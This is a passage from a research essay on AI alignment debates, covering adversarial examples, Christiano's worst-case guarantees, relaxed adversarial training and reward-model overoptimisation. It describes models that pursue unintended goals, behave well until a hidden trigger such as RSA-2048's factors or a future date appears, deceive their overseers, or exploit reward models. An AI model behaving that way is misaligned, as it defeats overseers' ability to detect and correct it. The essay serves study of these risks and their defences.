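Szegedy and colleagues found that many altered images fool several networks at once, and Davis notes that the networks often agree on the same wrong label. The word "squiggles" suggests quirks left by a crude search, but these would not fully explain the shared errors, because such quirks should differ from network to network.

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues offered a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). As *Ironing Out the Squiggles* recounts, they trained a network entirely on adversarial examples and tested it on ordinary photographs. To a person, the training set might look like birds labelled "bicycle" and bicycles labelled "bird", each altered to fool an earlier network into giving that label. The new network still did well on the ordinary photographs. The alterations must therefore have contained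 patterns that help predict the class, although people do not notice them.

On this account, gradient descent fit the labels well, but the labels didn't fully specify what people wanted, because they didn't rule out using patterns that no human can see. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that labels underdetermine the function, but it weakens the idea that gradient descent is simply too crude to find a good one. The sphere experiment suggests that crudeness is also part of the problem.

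Davis tentatively concluded that Christiano's side of the dispute looked better in 2024 than in 2018. One reason was the digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained adversarially. Attacks on it mostly failed until the changes were large enough to alter the digit itself, for instance by deleting part of the loop of a 9 to make a 4. In a more striking experiment, Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo trained photograph classifiers to resist L2 changes of up to 10, then attacked them with changes of up to 30, still far less than the usual distance between unrelated photographs. The altered images changed the judgements of human subjects who saw them for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of the same size had no effect. Gaziv and colleagues called these short routes from one category to another "wormholes".

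The classifiers had come much closer to human perception, and Davis took this as a clue that better and perhaps more expensive methods could remove the squiggles. The result is good evidence that the mismatch in images can shrink. It also shows that small, carefully chosen changes can fool people, at least at a glance, so a network that copied human judgement perfectly would copy that weakness. The progress had taken about a decade, and a commenter on the essay replied that if the first transformative AI systems learn slightly wrong values, a solution ten years later may not matter much.

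### The argument in 2022 and 2025

Yudkowsky's best-known statement of his pessimism is *AGI Ruin* (2022), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. Its main evidence that training fails to produce the intended goals is human evolution. Natural selection optimised people for reproductive success, yet people invented contraception. Its points on why training fails never mention adversarial examples.

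Several of these points continue the 2018 dispute. One is a reply to Christiano's proposal to retrain on whatever inputs cause trouble. Developers cannot let a lethally dangerous system make mistakes and then correct it, so its good behaviour has to carry over from safer training conditions. Another is that failed predictions expose false beliefs, but nothing comparable corrects a goal that fits every training case and diverges from the intended goal elsewhere. A third is the claim that human raters make systematic errors, so a system that learned their ratings perfectly would learn the errors too. This makes the squiggle argument less important, because even a learner without squiggles would fail.

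MIRI also sets a low bar for success, much lower than a perfect copy of human values. Yudkowsky writes in the essay that he would accept a powerful AI with a less than fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. The argument therefore works only if the flaws in a learned boundary are almost certain to be fatal, and experiments on images cannot show that.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its central claim is that an artificial superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone on Earth (quoted in *IABIED Book Review*). Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argued in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book offers little evidence for this. The book's fourth chapter says that a powerful AI's preferences might be so chaotic that training it twice would give different results. A related article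 pictures many differently shaped AIs that all pass the same test, so nobody can know which one training will produce.

In a later online discussion of that article and the book, Davis argued that adversarial examples do not support this view. Davis agreed that robust image classification remains unsolved, but said the work of Ilyas and colleagues suggests that networks often pick up regularities in the data that people cannot see, which is a different problem from an unpredictable choice among countless functions. Davis cited two other findings that suggest training is predictable. Felix Draxler and colleagues (2018) found that the results of separate training runs are connected by continuous paths along which the loss stays low. Luca Moschella and colleagues (2022) found that models trained on different data develop internal representations so similar that one model can use another's without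 further training.

The person Davis was arguing with replied that the conclusion still holds, because developers may still get an AI they did not intend if the data contain regularities they cannot see. That seems right, and Davis did not claim that aligning a superintelligence would be easy. But whether the mismatch is systematic or chaotic affects what researchers can do about it. They can study a systematic mismatch in weaker systems before the stakes are high, but they would learn little from a chaotic one. Adversarial examples tend to transfer between networks, which is evidence that the mismatch is at least partly systematic.

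### From pictures to deference

A classifier's boundary for "panda" differs from the human one on rare, carefully altered images. Developers would teach an AI to defer to people by the same kind of training, probably from fewer and less consistent labels, so its learned boundary for deference would probably have errors as well. The classifier's errors don't show whether errors about deference would matter.

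Christiano thought the target was large enough to hit anyway. He wrote that even the vaguest understanding of people is enough to guess that they would not approve of an AI killing them. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* mentions a related argument from Katja Grace, that image generators draw realistic faces without leaving anything out. Both arguments concern performance on ordinary cases, but adversarial examples are failures on inputs that people find easy. AlexNet, for example, labelled altered photographs "ostrich" when they were clearly not of ostriches. A model might therefore place an act just outside the forbidden region even though it is clearly forbidden by human standards. This possibility is the best reason to take the analogy seriously, and it is a reason not to rely on a wide margin unless someone has tested that margin adversarially.

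The analogy is weaker for motives. A classifier has none, so its errors cannot show whether a system that understands deference would want to defer. Yudkowsky doubted that it would, and compared a deferential superintelligence to one that believes 51 is a prime number. Such a mind may be possible, but the belief conflicts with the rest of its arithmetic and becomes harder to keep the more carefully it reasons. Deference, he argued, conflicts in the same way with almost any goal an AI might pursue. If he is right, even a perfect image classifier would offer little reassurance about alignment. If he is wrong, adversarial examples suggest that a system that generally accepts correction would still make occasional misjudgements, which is a serious problem only when one misjudgement can be irreversible.

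### Missing attacks and missing labels

Christiano's prediction relied on adversarial training. For images, this requires the trainer to specify which changes the adversary may make and to know the correct answer for every altered input. An Lp limit defines the allowed changes and keeps them small enough that the original label stays correct. For example, a photograph of a panda is still a photograph of a panda after each pixel value shifts by at most 8 brightness steps.

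A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* objected that human values come with neither a limit on the adversary nor a ready way to label new situations. If the adversary is a superintelligence optimising the whole world, the trainer may have to assume that it can do anything. Trainers also can't simply give a situation the same label as a similar one, since a small change to a plan can ruin it, just as one wrong character can crash a program. They could ask people to judge each new situation, but current methods need so many labels that this would be slow and expensive. Human judgement may also have adversarial examples, as the wormholes suggest.

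Christiano's plan tries to avoid both gaps. The overseers, with help from AI assistants, would search for any input on which the new model behaves malignly, instead of listing the allowed attacks. He admitted that simply asking for such an input would not work, and he called finding a version that does an important research goal. The overseers would also need to recognise only malign behaviour, not rank every possible outcome, which should make labelling much easier. MIRI disputes even this, arguing that people cannot tell from a much smarter system's output whether its consequences will be good.

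## The view that alignment needs worst-case guarantees that may be out of reach

Christiano was more hopeful in that exchange, but he also thought alignment might prove impossible, partly for a related reason. In a February 2018 essay, he wrote that powerful systems need a worst-case guarantee because they may be able to do irreversible damage quickly when they fail. He thought the difficulty of achieving this was one of the most likely reasons that nobody would manage to align systems built with current machine learning methods. He still hoped it was achievable, and most of the essay lists ways to try.

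### A model of catastrophe

Christiano had already defined the problem in *Learning with catastrophes*, which he wrote in 2016 and republished in 2019. The essay defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that nobody is willing to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. An agent works through a series of episodes, each of which produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of everything the agent observed and did. The trainer has an "oracle", such as a human reviewer, who can say whether any transcript is catastrophic. The oracle can also judge invented transcripts, so training can begin before the agent has acted in the world. Once the agent is acting, it has no time to consult the oracle, and a single catastrophic transcript counts as complete failure. The aim is to earn as much reward as the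 best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision.

With unlimited computing power and unlimited access to the oracle, this is easy:

1. Run the agent in every possible environment and have the oracle check each transcript.
2. If a transcript is catastrophic, train the agent on it with a reward of −1 and start again.
3. When no catastrophic transcript remains, let the agent act for one real episode, then repeat.

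A competent learner needs only a limited number of corrections, so the process ends. But the search in step 1 is impractical, because even an episode with just 20 observations, each with 1,000 possible values, has 10⁶⁰ possible sequences. Christiano therefore suggested replacing the search with an adversary, a second model that plays the part of the environment and is rewarded whenever it causes the agent to produce a catastrophe. The agent acts in the world only after the adversary has failed many times in a row. This is adversarial training with catastrophes in place of wrong labels, and it works only if the adversary is at least as effective at provoking failures as the world is.

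In *Alignment Newsletter #43* (2019), the alignment researcher Rohin Shah doubted that agents need separate training against catastrophes, because he thought even a weak corrigible agent would know enough to avoid them. Wei Dai replied, and Shah agreed, that without such training an agent might look corrigible to its trainers and then pursue some other goal once deployed.

Shah also pointed out that no agent can be safe if the environment can do anything and the oracle judges only outcomes, since a flood may destroy a city whatever the agent does. Christiano's definition partly covers this, because it counts a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision in circumstances it could fairly be expected to handle. Shah replied that the oracle must then decide whether the agent could have known that its action would end badly, which is hard, and that the essay should have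 said so openly. A person might manage this for a weak agent, but a powerful agent might do something catastrophic that looks harmless, so Christiano wanted the judge to be a team of people and AI systems more competent than the agent.

### Benign and malign failures

Christiano's 2018 essay narrowed the goal further by distinguishing benign failures from malign ones. In a benign failure, the system meets a situation it does not understand and performs badly. It may behave erratically or serve an outside attacker. For example, a trading program might misread a garbled price feed and sell everything. In a malign failure, the system still acts competently but pursues a goal that nobody intended, as when the trading program understands the feed and moves the money to an account its owners cannot reach.

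Christiano wanted guarantees only against malign failures. He compared benign failures to security vulnerabilities. Like human incompetence, they can be disastrous when the stakes are high, but they do not consistently push the world away from what people value. He thought it was neither necessary nor possible to eliminate them in the worst case. He considered malign failures a threat to humanity's future even without other dangerous technology, but also less likely and perhaps avoidable altogether. Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* took a similar position. It held that robustness to arbitrary mistakes is too much to ask of agents, since people do not meet that standard either, but that an agent does need to be trying to do what people want in every situation. Corrigibility seemed to Shah like an especially easy form of this requirement to verify, because it does not appear to depend on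 the kind of work the agent does.

A benign error can turn into a malign one. Suppose a system predicts someone's preferences and then searches every available strategy for the one that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is slightly wrong, the search will favour strategies that exploit the error, so an innocent mistake ends up directing a great deal of intelligence against the person's real wishes. Christiano hoped that training for corrigible behaviour, instead of the best possible behaviour, would stop benign errors from becoming malign, but he called this hope highly speculative. If benign errors regularly do become malign, the guarantee has to cover them too.

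He also assumed an overseer much smarter than the model in training, who could recognise a malign output on seeing it. The staged plan was meant to provide this overseer by having people work with many copies of an earlier, weaker assistant, a method he called amplification. He suspected that other safety researchers were so pessimistic about reliability partly because they pictured the model as smarter than its overseer.

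### Adversarial training and the failures it leaves

However hard an adversary searches, it will probably miss some failures. Christiano illustrated this by supposing that an adversary finds the Nth failure 2ᴺ seconds after starting its search. The 24th then takes about 194 days and the 25th slightly more than a year, so a year of searching finds 24. A search with a thousand times the computing power would find only ten more in that time, because 2¹⁰ is about a thousand.

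If a million copies of the model run for ten years, and each second of use is as likely to expose a failure as a second of testing, that is enough use to expose 48 failures. The trainers found and corrected at most 34 of these. The doubling rule is invented, and nobody knows the real curve, but under any rule of this kind extra computing power uncovers few additional failures. Making each failure easier to find helps much more. If some aid cut the time for the Nth failure from 2ᴺ to 2^(N/2) seconds, one year of testing on the original computers would uncover 49.

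Most of Christiano's suggestions are aids of this sort. The trainers could show the adversary the model's internals, or let it alter some of the model's internal calculations directly instead of finding an input that has the same effect. They could count the adversary as successful if it merely triggers reasoning in the model that might lead to catastrophe in other circumstances. They could also simplify the model's inputs to make them easier to fake, or strengthen the adversary through amplification. These aids need limits, because an adversary with complete control of the internal calculations can make any model misbehave. The trainers must allow it enough control to reproduce every failure that could arise naturally, but not so much that a safe model fails as well.

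Shah agreed that an adversary with enough extra information might find every kind of failure, but thought it would be harder to know that it had. Christiano set a somewhat lower standard in 2018, writing that the adversary has to be much more likely to find a bad input in training than the model is to encounter one in use. How much more likely depends on how common malign models are to begin with. If half of all trained models are malign and the adversary exposes 99% of those, a model that passes has about a 1% chance of being malign. If 99.9% of trained models are malign, a model that passes the same test has a 91% chance of being malign. So even a very good adversary gives little assurance unless there is some other reason to expect that training usually goes well.

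The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano later founded, has looked for a way to avoid this search. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* notes that when catastrophic behaviour is extremely rare, testers may not be able to search long enough to find even one example. It proposes estimating how often such behaviour would occur without first finding an example.

### Verification and the missing specification

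Verification aims to prove that no input makes the system behave badly. Certified robustness gives such a proof for image classifiers, but only within a tiny region around each photograph. Christiano saw two obstacles to proving more. One is complexity, since it is extremely hard to prove anything about a network large enough to be interesting. He thought this might be manageable if developers trained the network to be easy to verify and tried to prove only an easy property that it satisfies by a wide margin.

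The other obstacle looked worse. A proof needs a specification, an exact statement of what counts as bad behaviour. In the image case the specification is simple: the label must stay the same. Nobody can write down an equally exact statement of what it means to act against human interests. Christiano offered three partial answers:

- The trainers could use a learned model of the overseer as the specification. It could be slow and very reliable, because they would need it only during training, and verification would then show that a faster model always agrees with it.
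- If they had a trusted model at the first stage of the staged plan, they could use it to build a trusted overseer, verify the next model against that overseer, and continue in this way. The first stage might be easier because it could involve weaker models and a narrower range of questions.
- They could do without a complete specification and have a checker look for catastrophes over a deliberately enlarged set of attacks, including some that correspond to no real input.

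Enlarging the set of attacks can make a model easier to verify, but it can also make a safe model fail verification. For example, a model that computes 3x − 2x for an input x between 0 and 1 just outputs x, so its output never exceeds 1. A verifier can't check every x individually, but it can bound the whole range at once. Since 3x is at most 3 and −2x is at most 0, the output is at most 3. This calculation takes a single step and holds for every input, but it treats the two x's as if they could differ. If any output above 2 counts as a catastrophe, the verifier will report a possible catastrophe that no real input can cause. The trainers would then have to find a model that passes this loose calculation, which is a stricter requirement than being safe.

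Shah thought the missing specification was a "deal-breaker" unless verification was combined with other methods, and admitted to not understanding the specific method behind the third proposal. Passing a guarantee from one model to the next seemed possible to Shah in theory but very computationally demanding, because most verification techniques consult the specification freely, and here each consultation would mean running a slow overseer. Christiano answered that a slow specification should make verification only somewhat more demanding. Shah then argued that a worst-case guarantee would need vastly more consultations than training does, and that the ratio would grow as the environment became more complex. Christiano replied that this need not hold if the property is easy, meaning that every model has a close neighbour that satisfies it, while the task itself uses almost all of the model's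 capacity. Shah agreed that the amount of computation was not a clear obstruction. Neither had a worked example, so the exchange does not settle how much computation verification would need.

### Looking inside the model

Christiano's third technique was transparency, or examining a network's internal workings to learn why it behaves as it does. He imagined aliens who breed humans to do mathematics and test them only by their answers. The humans might solve every problem for generations, but only because they believe they will die otherwise, and they would stop as soon as they saw a chance to escape. Aliens who saw only the answers would not know this, though they could find out by reading the humans' thoughts.

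He thought transparency was much better suited to malign failures than to benign ones. A malign failure uses the model's intelligence, which training produced only by rewarding the model's behaviour on the training data. The parts of the network that would carry out the malign behaviour must therefore also do something during training, so an investigator can look for them during training instead of imagining every future input. In some sense, the model must also check during training whether the conditions for misbehaving hold.

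Shah at first thought Christiano's argument assumed that a model cannot act intelligently outside its training data, and he was not confident that this was true. Christiano clarified that he was claiming only that whatever makes a model intelligent outside that data must have been useful in training. Shah accepted this, but also objected that transparency adds safety without guaranteeing it, since nobody is likely to prove that a set of tools reveals every possible failure in a form people can understand.

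Christiano himself warned that if trainers correct each failure the tools reveal, over many rounds, they may remove only the failures they understand and leave the others. He advised any team that was at all unsure of its methods to treat the discovery of one potential catastrophe as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

### Inputs that nobody can produce in training

In an updated version of the essay, Christiano gave an example that defeats even an adversary with perfect understanding of the model. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, published as a challenge, whose two prime factors nobody has publicly identified. Suppose a model behaves well until its input contains those two primes and badly from then on. The model can easily check for them by multiplying two numbers and comparing the result with RSA-2048. But the adversary would have to factor RSA-2048 to trigger the bad behaviour,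 so it can read the rule in the model's workings and still be unable to produce an input on which the model fails. Someone may factor the number years later, and the model will then misbehave in use.

Christiano called the example silly, but many other conditions are easy to check and hard to produce. *Low vs high stakes alignment*, a reader's notes on his framework, suggests a blockchain (a public ledger that takes enormous computing power to extend) at a length it won't reach until 2030. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, which Evan Hubinger wrote in 2019 after doing research at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance, mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though nobody knew at the time whether one existed. Hubinger's simplest example is the date. An adversary can type "2030" into an input but cannot fake that year's news in convincing detail.

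These cases differ from ordinary rare errors, and Hubinger calculated how far plain testing can deal with the ordinary kind. Suppose a model behaves acceptably on all n training inputs, it will meet m inputs in use, and the two sets come from the same source. If every possible failure rate was equally likely beforehand, the chance of at least one unacceptable act in use is

m / (m + n + 1).

After a million clean training inputs, the risk is about 0.1% over a thousand uses but 50% over a million. The assumption about failure rates is deliberately cautious. Still, testing gives good assurance only if people use the system much less than they have tested it, and people rarely build a system to use it so little. Hubinger found that the risk falls steeply if one bad act is recoverable and only several would be disastrous. If failures are independent, a 1% chance of one bad act means roughly a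 0.01% chance of two.

A hidden trigger makes the calculation useless, because the trigger appears in use but not in training. Removing every difference between training and use would help a good deal, even against a model that is trying to misbehave, because the model could not tell the two apart and would have to choose at random when to misbehave. If it cooperates with probability p on each of n training inputs and m inputs in use, its chance of getting through training and then misbehaving at least once is pⁿ(1 − pᵐ). This is highest when pᵐ = n/(n + m). A model that cooperates at this rate and gets through training will misbehave in use with probability m/(m + n), almost the same as in the innocent case. But it is hard to see how developers could remove every clue, especially if the model searches for them.

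### Relaxing the adversary's task

Christiano's answer to the RSA-2048 problem was relaxed adversarial training, which lets the adversary describe a dangerous input instead of producing it. He called such a description a pseudo-input. An example is "an input that contains the prime factors of RSA-2048". An overseer who understands the model can judge from the description alone that the model would behave badly on such an input, and the trainers can penalise the model without anyone factoring the number.

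Under a worst-case guarantee, a model need only behave acceptably on every input, not perform well. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* takes its notion of "acceptable" behaviour from Christiano. The notion must be strict enough that people can be happy with a model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high average reward, but not so strict that it makes a hard task much harder. An honest mistake is acceptable, and so is doing nothing useful. Pseudo-inputs must allow the adversary to find a bad one easily if any exists, and a good model to behave acceptably on all of them.

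The conditions for pseudo-inputs conflict. If the adversary may offer any description, it can offer "inputs that would make this model want to kill everyone", and no model can behave well on those by definition. Christiano proposed to restrict the permitted descriptions. Hubinger preferred to allow nearly all of them and weigh each by how likely it is to come true:

penalty = P(the description fits an input met in use) × P(the model behaves unacceptably, given that it fits).

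Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that the factors of RSA-2048 will turn up in use, and a 95% chance that the model misbehaves if they do. The penalty is the product of these probabilities, 0.095, which is large. For the description that includes misbehavior by definition, the second probability is 1. But if the model is safe, the first is close to zero, so the penalty is too.

Factoring is no longer needed, but someone still has to supply the two probabilities. Hubinger assigned this task to an amplified version of the model, for instance a person who can consult the model and inspect it with transparency tools. The amplified version should know everything the model knows, including which conditions the model reacts to. But if the model is already deceptive, an overseer built from it may be deceptive too. Hubinger proposed using an earlier version that people still trust,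 and checking often enough that the model never becomes able to deceive its overseer between checks. If the overseer finds unacceptable behaviour, the trainers retrain from the point just before it appeared.

Catching a bad model may be easier than confirming that a good one is acceptable. The overseer starts out uncertain and stays that way unless the model is transparent enough to remove the doubt, so a model that hides its workings fails the check by default, but so does a good model whose workings are unreadable. Hubinger therefore considered it critical that there be a model that an overseer can confirm to be acceptable with high confidence, and that is also about as capable as its rivals and not too hard to find. He wrote that the approach has little chance of working without transparency methods that make this possible.

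One reader objected that training against the overseer's verdict might teach the model to look acceptable while still behaving badly, making the bad behaviour harder to detect. Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns. He replied that the verdict has to be reliable only before the model becomes deceptive, while trainers still face ordinary overfitting, where a model learns the quirks of its training signal, rather than an opponent trying to trick them. He hoped to solve this by enforcing some easily checked condition that rules out deception. Shah welcomed the work but doubted its suggestion to divide future models into separate parts for representing the world, searching for plans and holding the objective, because intelligent systems may not divide so neatly.

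### How much of this rests on image classifiers

Very little of the case for this view rests on unsolved adversarial robustness. Christiano's 2018 essay cites research on adversarial examples to illustrate adversarial training and verification, but does not use the failed defences as evidence that a guarantee is out of reach. He is pessimistic because some failures are irreversible, because use in the world will test a system more thoroughly than its trainers can, and because an intelligent system may behave differently when it recognises a change in its circumstances. These reasons do not depend on anyone having fooled an image classifier. *Handling adversarial errors*, an early Arbital essay, likewise argues from how systems learn in general. The decisions that matter most may be a tiny part of what a learner does, so it may never get feedback on them. The essay concludes that a system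 proven to work even when its errors are adversarial would be safe from this problem and from similar ones that nobody has thought of.

Whether alignment needs worst-case guarantees depends more on how much harm a single decision can do than on any result about images. Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* considers a setting in which no single decision can do much harm, so good average performance and continual retraining are enough. Someone who expects powerful AI to work mostly in such settings, with people able to reverse its errors, can accept everything Christiano says about worst-case performance and still be optimistic about alignment.

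Adversarial training, one of his three techniques, has only partly succeeded even on images, where trainers can specify the allowed changes and already know the right labels. That is a discouraging sign for harder settings. A commenter on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* drew a broader conclusion while discussing Redwood Research's attempt to train a language model out of one kind of catastrophic failure. The commenter expected full adversarial robustness to be impossible for language models with current techniques, and expected most worst-case assumptions to make alignment impossible too. The commenter therefore favored relying on fewer worst-case assumptions, because many assumptions grounded in experiments would, the commenter thought, hold up to human-level AI.

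Christiano did not ask for a guarantee against benign failures, such as a classifier calling a panda an ostrich. Developers could learn to rule out malign behaviour even if classifiers always remain easy to fool. Someone could also build a perfectly robust classifier and still have no way to find a model that behaves malignly only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048.

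## The view that AI systems will exploit the models used to train them

FAR AI's March 2023 argument about helper models relies much more on evidence from image classifiers than Christiano's did. In *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems*, a team led by Adam Gleave, FAR AI's chief executive, took the record of broken defences as a sign that attackers can exploit almost any learned system, including the helper models used to train a developer's main system. Their best guess was that an attacker with moderate resources could exploit every current system that does a non-trivial task. They cited language models and a Go program that plays better than any person, as well as image classifiers.

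### Training in place of an attacker

The clearest case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to turn a language model into an assistant.

1. The main model writes pairs of answers to many prompts, and people choose the better answer in each pair.
2. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices. It can then score any answer, including ones that nobody has read.
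3. A training algorithm adjusts the main model's parameters so that its answers get higher scores.

Step 3 closely resembles a gradient attack on a classifier, with the reward model in place of the classifier and the answers in place of the pixels. The training algorithm holds the reward model fixed and adjusts the main model's parameters so that its answers score higher. If the reward model overrates some kind of bad answer, the algorithm will tend to find it and train the main model to give it.

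This version of the argument applies even if there is no human attacker and the main model has no information about the reward model's existence. Gleave and colleagues noted that the "adversary" may just be gradient descent. Keeping hostile people away from the system would not help, because training itself creates the pressure to exploit the reward model.

Flaws in the main system caused less concern than flaws in the helper models used to train it. An aligned but exploitable main system is not necessarily dangerous and might be able to repair itself, whereas a flawed helper affects what the main system learns to do.

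### Ability and incentive

Gleave and colleagues used their own judgement to rate five families of alignment methods on how able the main system would be to exploit its helper and how much incentive it would have to do so. Ability depends on computing power and on how much information the main system has about the helper. The incentive is strongest when training directly maximises the helper's output.

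| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model, such as RLHF | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge work that is hard to judge unaided | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning, in which the main system copies human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
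| Christiano's staged plan, with imitation as the training method | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools, such as adversarial tests and transparency methods | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Incentive matters more than ability in these ratings. In the staged plan, the main system consists of many copies of its helper, so it is well placed to find the helper's weaknesses. But it gains nothing by giving those copies questions that make them fail, though a single bad answer could still spread to every later answer that relies on it. An auditing tool provides no training signal, so the main system has no direct incentive to fool it. Some pressure to do so returns if developers change the training after each failed audit and keep whichever version passes.

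Imitation learning is among the safest methods because the main system is trained only to match a fixed set of examples. The worst it would normally do is copy the examples' quirks. But imitation learning reaches only about human performance, so developers who want more have a reason to use riskier methods.

### Will helpers still be exploitable?

*AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* also estimates a 20% chance that robustness will be solved before transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did), a 45% chance that it will be solved afterwards and a 35% chance that it will never be solved. In the last two cases, which total 80%, developers would have to align the first transformative systems using helper models that those systems could exploit.

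Adversarial robustness counted as solved if nobody could in practice exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. This was a low bar, since a system could meet it even if attackers could always trick it into giving them 10% more in a trade.

Gleave and colleagues thought an early solution was unlikely because a decade of research had made limited progress. They thought a later one was more likely, because transformative AI would give people a much stronger financial reason to fix the problem and could do some of the research. They compared this to cryptography, where people broke one cipher after another until mathematicians designed some that have withstood decades of attack. But progress in machine learning also helps attackers, and general intelligence does not make people immune to manipulation, as cults show. These reasons explain the order of the three estimates but do not determine the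 numbers. Someone who expected transformative AI to take many decades could reasonably put the first estimate much higher.

### Overoptimisation of reward models

Reward models provide the most direct evidence. Overoptimisation occurs when further training against a reward model raises the score it gives but lowers the quality the score is supposed to measure. Nathan Lambert calls this common in his course slides on RLHF.

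Measuring precisely how much AI systems exploit reward models would take an enormous number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

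They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n, leaves the language model unchanged, has it write n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. To measure how far either method had moved the answers from where they started, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 when n is 1,000 and 10 when n is 60,000. Writing d for its square root, they found that the gain in gold score closely followed

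best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimisation reduces that improvement. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. The best-of-n curve then peaks at d = 2.5, which means choosing from about 1,400 answers, with a gain of 1.25. Choosing from 60,000 gives a gain of only 1.16, although the proxy scores the chosen answer higher. These values are invented, but the shape of the curve is well supported. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

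Simple random error in the proxy would not produce this decline. If a proxy's score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of any increase in the score is real, so quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. For quality to fall, the errors must get worse as answers become less like those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were better in its training data, a proxy might keep rewarding length long after extra words stop helping. Gao and colleagues thought errors of this kind were mainly responsible for the decline. Such errors are also the most similar to adversarial examples.

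Some of the results are encouraging. β fell smoothly as the proxies grew, which suggests that larger reward models are harder to exploit. More training data also helped. A main model with 6 billion parameters overoptimised no more than one with 1.2 billion, which is some evidence against the idea that a more capable main system will exploit its helper more. But that comparison covers only two sizes, and none of these models could have manipulated a reward model on purpose. Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might stop working for models that can.

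Large reward models are still vulnerable to a deliberate search for their errors. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes training a model to write poor answers that a target reward model scores highly. This worked even against a reward model with 340 billion parameters. Adding these answers to the reward model's training data made it more robust, as adversarial training does for image classifiers, and reduced exploitation in later training.

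### Greenblatt's reply

In the comments on the post, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that a weak reward model means developers need more data, but does not make RLHF fail, because they can keep collecting human judgements on the main model's latest answers. Suppose the main model learns to produce long, confident nonsense because the reward model scores it highly. People will mark down the nonsense in the next batch, and the retrained reward model will no longer favour it. The reward model only has to be roughly right about the answers the main model currently tends to give, not every possible answer, and developers can limit how much the main model changes between batches.

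Greenblatt added that larger models seem to need less feedback, and that companies have strong commercial reasons to reduce it further. His reply resembles Christiano's answer to Yudkowsky, that developers can retrain a model on whatever inputs cause trouble. Greenblatt's reply assumes that the main model cannot fool the people giving the feedback. He treated the risk that it could as a separate problem.

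Gleave accepted much of this but thought the extra data could make an enormous difference. A reward model might have 30 weaknesses, for example, and an exploit might use any combination of them. If each human correction fixes one weakness wherever it appears, about 30 corrections are enough. If each correction fixes only the exact combination that people saw, the reward model may need up to 2³⁰ corrections, or about a billion. The number of corrections grows in proportion to the number of weaknesses in the first case and exponentially in the second. In the exponential case, Gleave wrote, developers might as well drop the reward model and have people score the main model's answers directly.

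He also doubted that this accidental form of adversarial training would work better than the deliberate kind, which had left models vulnerable. And he expected training to need more feedback over time. RLHF has needed little because it has mostly brought out abilities that a language model already had from reading human text. Teaching a model to do something better than any person would take far more feedback, so developers would be tempted to rely on the reward model for longer between corrections.

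### Evidence on retraining

Gao and colleagues had worked out what their reinforcement learning formula implies for this kind of retraining. Suppose the main model covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances simply add up, the total gain is

k × (d/k) × (α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

The highest gain this allows is proportional to k, so doubling the number of rounds would double it. That would strongly support Greenblatt's position, but Gao and colleagues expected the rule to break down beyond some number of rounds.

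In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the experiment with small models. Their main model had 410 million parameters, their reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a gold model with 7 billion again stood in for people. Overoptimisation tended to shrink over four rounds, as Greenblatt would expect. But the gains from most methods levelled off after three rounds, which did not fit the formula, and every method still showed a little overoptimisation after the fourth. Training each reward model on the comparisons from every round so far worked much better than the alternatives.

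These results don't look like the exponential case, but they come from very small models, and four rounds are too few to show how the need for data grows.

The closest thing to an exponential cost appears in Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a gold model with 70 billion. The best gain they could get from M comparisons grew roughly as the square root of ln M, which is very slow. They also proved that, in a simplified model of the problem, no method can gain more than

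σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the permitted KL divergence, σ measures how much the quality of answers varies, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. When data is the limiting factor, tripling the gain takes about nine times the logarithm of M, so a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need something like 10²⁷. Under the formula for repeated rounds, three batches of 1,000 would be enough.

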